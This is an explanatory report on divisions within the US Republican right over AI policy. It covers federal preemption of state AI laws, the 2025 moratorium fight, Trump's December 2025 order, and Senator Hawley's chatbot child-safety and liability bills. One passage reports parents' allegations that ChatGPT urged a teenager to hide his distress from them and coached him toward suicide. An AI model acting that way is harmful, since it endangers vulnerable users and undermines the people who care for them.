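# The populist right and the tech right on US AI policy and industry influence

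## The two Republican camps and what each wants from AI policy

Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, Republicans have disagreed publicly about how far government should restrain artificial intelligence. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want fast AI development and few rules. Its best-known members are David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who was Trump's chief AI adviser until March 2026, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The populist right consists of Republicans and activists who put workers, families and local control ahead of large technology companies. They include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, now a podcast host; Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee; and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who represented a Georgia district in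 the House until January 2026. Critics of the administration say the technology industry and its investors have captured federal AI policy. This dispute is a good test of that claim because it sets the industry's allies against people whose supporters Trump also needs.

The investors were late to support Trump. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco in June 2024. The next month Elon Musk endorsed him, as did Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who complained about the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency, AI and taxes. After the election Andreessen helped vet candidates for government posts, according to *JD Vance tries to mend the MAGA-Tech divide*, a 2025 article in The Verge. In an early quarrel between the two camps over immigration, Bannon attacked Musk for supporting H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad.

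Trump named Sacks White House "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. "Czar" is an informal Washington term for an adviser who coordinates policy across agencies. Sacks held the job as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows 130 days of work in a year. The cap applies to days worked, as Bose explained for Reuters, so the appointment could last well over a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) noted in a letter about Sacks that such employees work under looser ethics rules and that private firms may pay them for time spent on government work. On 26 March 2026, Sacks announced that his time in the job was up. He still formally advises the president as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members, The Daily Signal reported, include Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

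### What preemption means

Much of the quarrel is over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when federal law displaces state law without explicit wording, for example because nobody could obey both laws at once.

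An executive order cannot override state AI laws by itself. It is the president's instruction to the executive branch, as the law firm Steptoe puts it, and Congress has not enacted it. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws therefore struck down none of them. A federal agency can preempt state law through a valid regulation, but another law firm, ZwillGen, notes that courts make the final decision. The Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, stresses that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers, because the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* deference. Overriding state AI laws broadly and durably therefore requires Congress, where a handful of populist Republicans can have a lot of influence.

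### The tech right's case

A company usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Governing that a state rule on how companies train, evaluate or deploy models in effect binds the whole country, because companies cannot afford to build a version for each state. On this view, a legislature in Sacramento or Denver makes rules for Texans, who have no vote there. That ought to trouble believers in local control. The argument applies more strongly to rules about building models than to rules about using them. Colorado, for instance, passed a law on bias in AI systems that businesses and public bodies use for hiring, education and banking, and a bank could change its lending practice in Colorado alone.

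Another of the tech right's arguments, as Gage (2026) summarizes it in *The AI Factions*, is that regulation entrenches incumbents. Lawyers, audits and reports cost much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a giant can afford to comply with fifty sets of rules that would put a five-person startup out of business. In his December 2025 order, Trump made a similar complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

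Both arguments support a single set of rules, but neither is a reason to make the rules light, because a strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" standard. To justify that standard, the tech right also needs its claims about growth and China.

The growth argument is that AI will bring cures, cheap energy and a much larger economy, so any delay does harm. Vice President JD Vance made a version of this argument about workers in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (Vance, 2025), a speech at an Andreessen Horowitz conference in March 2025. He recalled the fear that cash machines would abolish bank tellers, and said that finance now employs more people in customer service than it did before the machines, at better pay. The argument relies heavily on this one example. Cash machines took over only one of a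 teller's tasks, while the populists fear systems that can do most of a job and most of the related jobs as well.

The tech right believes the United States is racing China on AI, and that hesitating would let China dominate the century. Vance pointed out that the United States builds about five commercial ships a year while China builds more than the rest of the world combined, and asked whether such a rival would pass up AI. When Trump signed the December order, he said that China is unified because President Xi has the only vote, and that "we have to be unified" too, according to LAist. If the race is as close as they believe, rules that slow the leading American developers would help China. A rule on what a chatbot may say to a twelve-year-old probably wouldn't slow them, and Sacks did not argue that it would. He said the administration would leave state child safety laws alone.

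### The populist case

The populists have several objections, and they do not all lead to the same policy. The one with the longest history in the Republican Party is state authority. Greene opposed the 2025 moratorium proposal, which would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, as a violation of states' rights. The objection is also practical, because Congress has passed no broad AI law and removing state laws first would leave a gap. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) applied the argument to local government. In Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000, hundreds of residents packed a gymnasium to question a $6 billion data center. The council approved it anyway, and a few weeks later voters removed every incumbent who was up for reelection. Hawley did not think engineers and venture capitalists in Palo Alto should set the rules.

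Harm to children is the objection with the widest appeal. Hawley cites parents who say a chatbot coached their son toward suicide, and a leaked Meta document that permitted "sensual" conversations with minors. He concludes that companies that profit from engagement will change only when the law makes them.

The populists think about AI and jobs with globalization in mind. Economists told factory towns that trade would enrich the country as a whole, and many of those towns never recovered. Hawley grants that automation may create work elsewhere, but says this is little comfort to people who cannot follow investment to a new industry or region. He also rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he regards work as a calling that gives a person standing in a community. Bannon makes a cruder argument. AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns* reported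 that he said on his podcast that AI could "crush the working class" and that this would hurt Republicans in the 2026 and 2028 elections.

Bannon calls the concentration of private power "technofeudalism". He argues that a few technology owners will set the terms for everyone who depends on their systems for work or trade, as feudal lords did for the people who lived on their land. This objection would apply even if AI proved safe and created plenty of jobs.

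The broadest objection is religious. Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that Silicon Valley's creed was transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature, and that it denied the worth of the common man. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that other speakers there also denounced transhumanism, on the same day that Zuckerberg sat beside Trump at a dinner nearby. Hawley argues that people are made in the image of God, so their worth does not depend on what they can do better than a machine. He also borrows C. S. Lewis's warning that power over nature ends as the power of some people over others. But religion does not settle the policy, since Vance, a Catholic, quoted Pope John Paul II in support of technology that raises the value of labor.

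Hawley combined these arguments in early June 2026, in a speech at a gala of American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The Dispatch reported that about 500 people attended, including senior staff of both men. A few hours earlier, Trump had signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models before release. Hawley warned that AI, left unchecked, would concentrate power in fewer hands than ever before. He said Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant". *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), his office's account of the speech, describes the covenant as a shared moral commitment to justice, the individual, labor and the poor. Hawley took care not to criticize Trump. The Dispatch read the speech as an implicit indictment of Vance for his position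 on AI and his friendships with investors.

Bannon has gone further in looking for allies. On 15 September 2026 he spoke after Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Both criticized the industry's owners. Sanders said that a handful of the world's richest people were making virtually all the decisions, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But they disagreed about China. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules. Bannon thus shares the tech right's view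 of China as the rival, and he is more hawkish on chip exports than Sacks, who supports selling advanced chips to Chinese customers.

Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about who should act. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, reported that Sanders looked to Congress, while Bannon wanted executive action by Trump because he thought legislation would take too long. But the day before, Trump had called existential fears about AI "a hoax" and ruled out new federal guardrails. The alliance has also brought little support in Congress. Bannon backs the proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt new data centers, but The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* counted no Senate co-sponsors in early September and 14 House supporters, all Democrats.

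The populists have activists outside Congress. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, chairs the group Humans First, which in June 2026 was planning rallies against data centers in five states, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026).

### Where two camps are too few

Most elected Republicans belong to neither camp. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in August 2026, divides the right into three groups: skeptics, techno-optimists and a pro-business middle. The skeptics are roughly the populist right, though the article also includes more conventional politicians, such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists are the smallest group but have the most money and the best access to the White House. The middle is by far the largest. It favors growth and dislikes regulation,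 and many of its members know or care little about AI policy. It usually sides with the techno-optimists and makes minor concessions to the skeptics, such as asking data centers to pay more for their power, but declines to restrict the centers.

This is one magazine's judgment, based on interviews and observation rather than a count of votes. Other observers divide the camps differently. In January 2026, a Daily Signal correspondent told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention, three of them united against the accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Still, the magazine's account is useful because it includes the large, loosely committed middle. If it is right about that middle, the tech right can usually get its way without persuading any populists, and the populists win only when they make an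 issue too politically damaging for the middle to ignore.

Vance, a former venture capitalist who rose in politics as a critic of globalization, does not fit either camp. In the March 2025 speech, he called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and argued that workers and innovators had both been hurt by forty years of policy that sent factories abroad and let firms rely on cheap labor instead of invention. He also told his hosts an unflattering story about their industry. At a Silicon Valley dinner around 2016, he had asked a chief executive what would replace the sense of purpose people lose with their jobs, and the executive answered "digital, fully immersive gaming".

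Vance's attempt to reconcile the two camps depends on AI making workers more valuable. If AI mostly replaces workers, the camps want different things, and his speech offered little to resolve that conflict. His remedies were tariffs, immigration enforcement, cheaper energy, lower taxes and deregulation, none of which places a duty on AI companies. On AI, he has sided with the tech right. In Paris in February 2025, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). In September 2026, he rejected calls to slow development and described AI companies' own requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). That phrase can appeal to both camps, since populists distrust the companies and startup investors distrust rules that large companies ask for. After heavy Republican losses in the November midterms,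 Vance returned to economic populism as he weighed a run for president in 2028. Political Wire's *JD Vance Embraces Economic Populism* (2026) mentions healthcare and wealth inequality as his themes, so it is unclear whether he will change his position on AI.

Public ownership of AI companies also divides opinion within each camp. In June 2026 Trump suggested that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, so that the public would become a partner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been pitching a version of the idea to officials since early 2025. Bannon wanted the government to force the companies to hand over half their equity, and Sanders proposed a bill that set the same share. The American Conservative found supporters and opponents of public stakes among both skeptics and techno-optimists.

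Supporters of the voluntary plan and of Sanders's bill want different things. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (Nolan, 2026) reported industry estimates that companies might donate 1% to 5% of their equity under the voluntary plan. For OpenAI, then valued at about $850 billion, that would be roughly $8.5 billion to $42.5 billion, a modest price for political goodwill before a stock market listing. Sanders's bill would give the government voting shares and board seats. A small passive stake would pay the public a dividend without changing who controls the companies. It would also give the government a financial interest in their share prices, which is awkward for a regulator.

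Support for a single national framework extends beyond the tech right. Blackburn, whom most accounts place among the populists, introduced a bill in December 2025 that would create one, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. A populist can accept preemption of state laws if the federal law that replaces them is strong enough.

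## How the populists fought federal limits on state AI laws

Supporters of preemption made four attempts between May 2025 and the end of 2026, first through a budget bill, then through the annual defense bill, then through an executive order, and finally through bills that offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state ones. Congress has passed none of the legislative proposals, but populist Republicans deserve more credit for the first defeat than for the later ones.

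### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium first appeared in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 package of tax and spending measures. It would have displaced state laws written specifically for AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", as Bullock (2026) put it in *Congress Should Do Something*. Republican leaders used reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, so the moratorium could pass without any Democratic votes. It had little chance in the Senate as a separate bill, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Republicans had only 53 seats.

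The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Few people had noticed the AI clause, and most of the opposition came afterward, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she had been unaware of the clause and posted on X, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." Because the bill passed by one vote, hers could have defeated the whole package. Party leaders could probably have won her back by dropping the clause, but before the vote they had no reason to.

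Republicans in state government saw more quickly what they would lose. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass legislation to protect children from AI. The Texas legislature meets every second year and had finished its session, so it could not have responded until 2027. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former Trump press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors. They supported the budget bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but not a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Their letter made it easier for a Republican senator to oppose the provision without seeming to oppose the president.

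Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was the moratorium's main champion in the Senate. Reconciliation bills may contain only measures that affect the budget, so Cruz rewrote the House's outright ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Hawley wanted to remove the whole provision.

An amendment to strike the clause needed 51 votes from the 100 senators, because an amendment fails on a tie. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, it would still need four Republicans. Woolf names Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republicans who rebelled. Blackburn would make four, which helps explain why Cruz worked so hard to get her support.

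Cruz offered Blackburn a moratorium of five years instead of ten, with exemptions for some state laws, including those on child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. The voice and likeness exemption mattered in Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics feared that companies would use those words to challenge almost any law the exemptions were meant to protect.

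Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. That night, Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that Congress couldn't free "tech bros" from regulation for a decade, although the deal had already cut the period to five years. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She said that Congress should first pass federal protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill she had long sponsored to make online platforms protect minors. Bannon's pressure probably influenced her, but its effect is hard to separate from that of child safety advocates, who had also objected and whose reasons were close to the one she gave.

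Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

The 99 votes to strike the moratorium greatly overstate the populists' strength. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realized "the votes weren't there". After that, a senator who voted to keep the moratorium would have annoyed governors and parents at home and gained nothing. Cruz himself voted to strike it. Many of the 99 senators would therefore have accepted the moratorium a day earlier. The small number of Republicans who were willing to defeat it beforehand is a better measure of the opposition.

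The close vote on the budget bill also helped the opponents. The bill passed the Senate 51–50 later that day, with Vance breaking the tie. Party leaders could not risk losing one more Republican over a clause that had little to do with taxes or spending.

### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Trump publicly asked Congress for a single federal standard and suggested the defense bill as one way to pass it.

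The must-pass defense bill was useful to Scalise because few members want to vote against the military. It also gave opponents less opportunity to remove preemption. During reconciliation, any senator could force a vote on removing the moratorium, but leaders of the two chambers usually settle the final defense bill in private, and members must accept or reject it whole. Opponents therefore had to keep preemption out of the text before the leaders finished it.

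Hawley, Greene and DeSantis objected, as did Democrats and a large group of state attorneys general from both parties. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final text left it out. Populists deserve less credit for this victory than for the one in July. The defense bill required 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Republican Party would have needed seven Democrats. Populist opposition made it harder for Republican leaders to insist on the measure, but Democrats could have blocked it without populist help.

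Greene took part in that fight as her alliance with Trump was collapsing. He withdrew his support for her in November 2025 after several disputes, most prominently over releasing government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. She announced that month that she would resign, and left the House on 5 January 2026. The populists lost a vote and one of their best-known voices in the House, but AI was not the main reason she left.

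### The December 2025 order

After failing twice in Congress, the administration turned to powers it already had. Trump signed the December 2025 order a few days after the defense bill was released without preemption. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave agencies several ways to pressure states.

The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws. States with laws on that list would lose access to federal broadband program money not needed to build networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce the laws while they received the money.

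Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that could override state rules. He told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The administration cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. It argued that if a developer changed a model's accurate results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, the new results would be false, so a state that required the change would be requiring deception.

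The order's exemptions are narrower than many summaries suggest, because they limit only a proposed bill. Trump told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, and states' own use of AI. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House promised not to target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but it could abandon that promise more easily than a written exemption.

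Each of these methods also has a legal weakness. One ground for lawsuits is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were elsewhere. The justices refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects in other states. The funding threat is open to challenge because Congress must state the conditions on federal grants clearly, and it attached no condition about AI laws when it created the broadband program in 2021. A Federal Trade Commission policy statement would explain the agency's view but would lack the force of a regulation.

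Hawley and DeSantis criticized the order. In an interview for *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026), Bannon called the quarrel behind the scenes "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". This time there was no bill for senators to amend or vote down, and Congress would have needed Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers, to overturn the order by statute.

Most of the resistance came from states. By June 2026 lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and Republicans had written some of them. In Illinois, legislators from both parties voted almost unanimously to make developers of advanced models hire independent auditors. Trump's order did not deter the bill's Democratic sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, who called her state "pretty independent". ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding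 money under the order.

The administration can cite one state's repeal of an AI law, in Colorado. It singled out the state's discrimination law in a new proposal in July 2026, but Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal. But governors in several states had already vetoed or weakened broad AI bills that they thought were too hard on the industry, so states would probably have pulled back somewhat anyway. State lawmakers moved toward narrower rules on chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks.

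The legal dispute was still going on in late November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal preemption move since the order, argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is slightly overstated because some federal regulations do preempt state law, but Congress has given no agency broad authority to regulate AI.

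### Bills that offered federal rules in exchange

The moratorium had offered the states nothing in return for giving up their AI laws. In 2026 the administration urged Congress to combine preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. Members of both parties were already working on similar deals, which divided the moratorium's opponents.

Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would create one federal rulebook to protect what she called "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Its child safety terms draw on the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care in their design to prevent certain harms to minors. Her draft would also place a duty of care on AI chatbot developers. The bill thus includes roughly what she had said was missing when she abandoned the deal with Cruz.

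She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce the bill, and that large technology companies contacted her "every single day" to push back on it. The companies evidently would not accept preemption on just any terms. Tim Estes, whose company AngelQ uses AI to make the internet safer for children, thought every part of Trump's coalition except its Big Tech donors could support the bill. He may have been too optimistic, because Joe Allen, a writer who works on Bannon's podcast, wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of AI companies and slow their progress as much as possible. Allen sees the burden of following many different laws as useful, and even a strict federal law would remove it.

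The other major trade began in the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Trahan wrote that she came to support it because of Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software weaknesses.

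For three years, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal office would license independent auditors to check the companies' work.

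Bullock, who studies AI law, gives the best argument for such a trade. Companies can satisfy California's law on frontier models with a document that contains very little information, and he thinks Elon Musk's xAI did so. Illinois requires audits, but the companies pay the auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. Federal officials could set minimum standards for the documents and the auditors, and they have far more staff and expertise than a state agency. Even so, Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good because its preemption was too broad.

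Which state laws the draft would block depended largely on what counted as "development". State laws on companion chatbots would survive, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, because they concern products already in use. But the draft counted a company's choice of training goals and its pre-release safety checks as development. A state could probably forbid a company to offer sexual conversations to children, but a law requiring the company to test for such conversations before releasing the model might not survive. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how judges would read it.

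The draft was certain to override some state rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said it would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and replace part of the state's requirement to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video with voluntary federal standards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, since states could no longer add protections as new harms appeared.

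Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It kept the audits, incident reports and risk plans, and set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to the preemption language and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

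In the Senate, Cruz began negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By September their draft went further than the House bill in regulating the most advanced models. Developers would have a duty of care to design these models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributed these terms to aides and others close to the talks, and the negotiators had published no text. They still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

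A power to block models would be much stricter than the "minimally burdensome" standard Trump had asked for nine months earlier, but it still might not satisfy the populists. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, while the populists' most popular complaints are about children and jobs. A populist could accept a bill that overrode only state laws on catastrophic risks and keep fighting for state chatbot laws. But a bill that overrode state AI laws generally would replace protections for children with rules about weapons, which would not meet the standard Blackburn set in 2025.

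The Senate negotiators could not finish their draft, so populists did not have to defeat it. Cantwell publicly raised concerns, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

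As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no general preemption of state AI laws. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will expire, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### Why a few senators can block a bill but not pass one

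The populists' victory in 2025 depended on unusual conditions. Republican leaders had chosen to pass the budget bill without Democrats, so they needed nearly all their own members. Democrats were united against the moratorium and any senator could force a separate vote on it, so four Republicans could decide the result.

The same four have much less power over an ordinary bill. If they joined all 47 Democrats to support strict rules for AI companies, they would have 51 votes, nine short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. They would also need Cruz or another chairman to move the bill through committee, Thune to give it time on the Senate floor, and House leaders to give it time in the House. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 67 senators and about 290 representatives to override him.

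A bipartisan trade would also weaken the populists' power to block a bill, which depends on most Democrats objecting to its terms too. If the four populists refused to support the trade, Thune would have 49 Republicans and would need 11 Democrats. Those votes would be difficult to get, but if Klobuchar could bring them, the populists could not stop the bill by themselves.

State AI laws stay in force while Congress does nothing, so delay helps the populists protect them. To put new federal duties on AI companies, though, they need the votes of colleagues who were content to let the moratorium die but have shown much less interest in replacing it.

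## Hawley's hearings and bills on children, jobs and liability

The populists won in Congress by blocking other people's bills, but Hawley also wants to put new duties on AI companies. He can make the case through the two Senate subcommittees he chairs, one on crime and counterterrorism and the other on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Neither obviously covers AI, but a chairman has wide freedom to choose his subject and witnesses. In August 2026 Hawley devoted a hearing of the crime subcommittee to surveillance pricing, in which sellers use AI and personal data to estimate the most each customer will pay. His witnesses included two progressive critics of corporate power and a union official, according to Kuttner's *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)* (2026).

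A chairman can also write to a company and demand documents, and reporters will usually cover the letter. But the company can decline a request for documents or an invitation to testify. Only a subpoena is compulsory, and a subcommittee chairman normally can't issue one on his own. He also can't bring a bill to the Senate floor, because the full committee's chairman and Thune decide that.

### The parents' hearing

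In September 2025 three parents told Hawley's crime subcommittee how chatbots had harmed their children. One was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son, Adam, began using ChatGPT for homework and over several months came to confide in it. In Hawley's account, Adam's parents allege that the chatbot urged him not to tell them he was struggling and coached him toward suicide. They sued OpenAI, which has denied responsibility for his death. Another witness was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after a long involvement with a character on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities.

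Three families can't show how often chatbots do this, and no court had tested their evidence. But their accounts gave specific examples of the danger and changed the chairman's priorities. Hawley said in Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* that talking to such parents and seeing the chats had convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act.

Two bills followed within six weeks. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, previewed the AI LEAD Act at the hearing and introduced it with Hawley at the end of September. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October, and bereaved parents joined him at his press conference.

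### Keeping minors away from AI companions

Hawley's main partner on the GUARD Act is Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Eighteen other senators have signed on, six of them Republicans, including Blackburn. The bill covers anyone who offers a chatbot to the public, but its strictest rules apply to "AI companions". The version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) that the Judiciary Committee sent to the floor defines these as chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional exchange with the user, for example by expressing affection or posing as a character.

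A company would have to verify the age of every user of a companion chatbot and bar anyone under 18. It could check a government ID or rely on a bank, phone or app store account with verified age information, but it could not rely on a typed birth date. It would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it was not human, and none could claim to be a licensed therapist or doctor.

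The bill would also create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $250,000. A company could not offer a chatbot if it knew, or recklessly ignored, that the chatbot engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or induced them to harm themselves or others. The US attorney general could seek civil penalties up to the same amount for breaking the rules on age checks, disclosures and companions. State attorneys general could seek only a court order to stop the violation. States could keep laws that protect users at least as well, so the bill avoids the dispute over preemption.

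The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes this approach. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, its analyst Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans failed to protect children on social media and would cut them off from useful chatbots. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Age checks also affect adults, since a company can't identify the children without checking everyone. An adult might not want to show identification before discussing an illness or a marriage with a companion chatbot.

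Hawley answers that society already restricts children's access to dangerous things. "We don't let kids drive or drink," he said in a speech excerpted in his office's *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025). The sponsors have also tried to limit the privacy risk. Companies could collect only the data they needed for the age check, could not sell or share it, and would have to delete it when they no longer needed it. The original bill required age checks for every chatbot, but the committee narrowed the requirement to companion chatbots. These changes address much of the privacy objection, though any store of identity documents is a target for thieves.

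The free speech objection is harder to judge. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling that upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites helps Hawley. But that case concerned material that states may lawfully keep from minors, and most of what a companion chatbot produces is not pornography, so a court might find a ban on the whole product too broad.

### Letting families sue

Durbin is the lead sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, and Hawley is his Republican partner. The bill would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over faulty ones. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared this to parents being able to sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures their child.

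An engineer can usually examine a broken toy car to find the defect, but a chatbot's defect is harder to identify because its replies depend on what the user writes. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), gives claimants several ways to win. They could show that a developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, or broke an explicit promise about it. They could also rely on strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the developer took every possible care. To prove careless design, a claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

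The bill applies mainly to developers. A business that uses someone else's AI system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. It might also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue in federal court. States could still give people stronger protection.

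The main objection is the cost of litigation. Even a company that wins may spend heavily on lawyers and experts, and a startup that adapts a larger company's model could face claims it can't afford to fight. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the victim sued afterward. The National Law Review warned that this could raise due process and fairness questions, because companies would face a standard that did not exist when they made their decisions.

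According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill does not prescribe the steps a company must take when it develops AI. That answers a complaint about red tape, but not one about lawsuits. Without prescribed steps, a company is also less certain about what a jury will accept. The bill adds to this uncertainty because a product can still be found defective even if it complies with safety regulations.

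### One case under both bills

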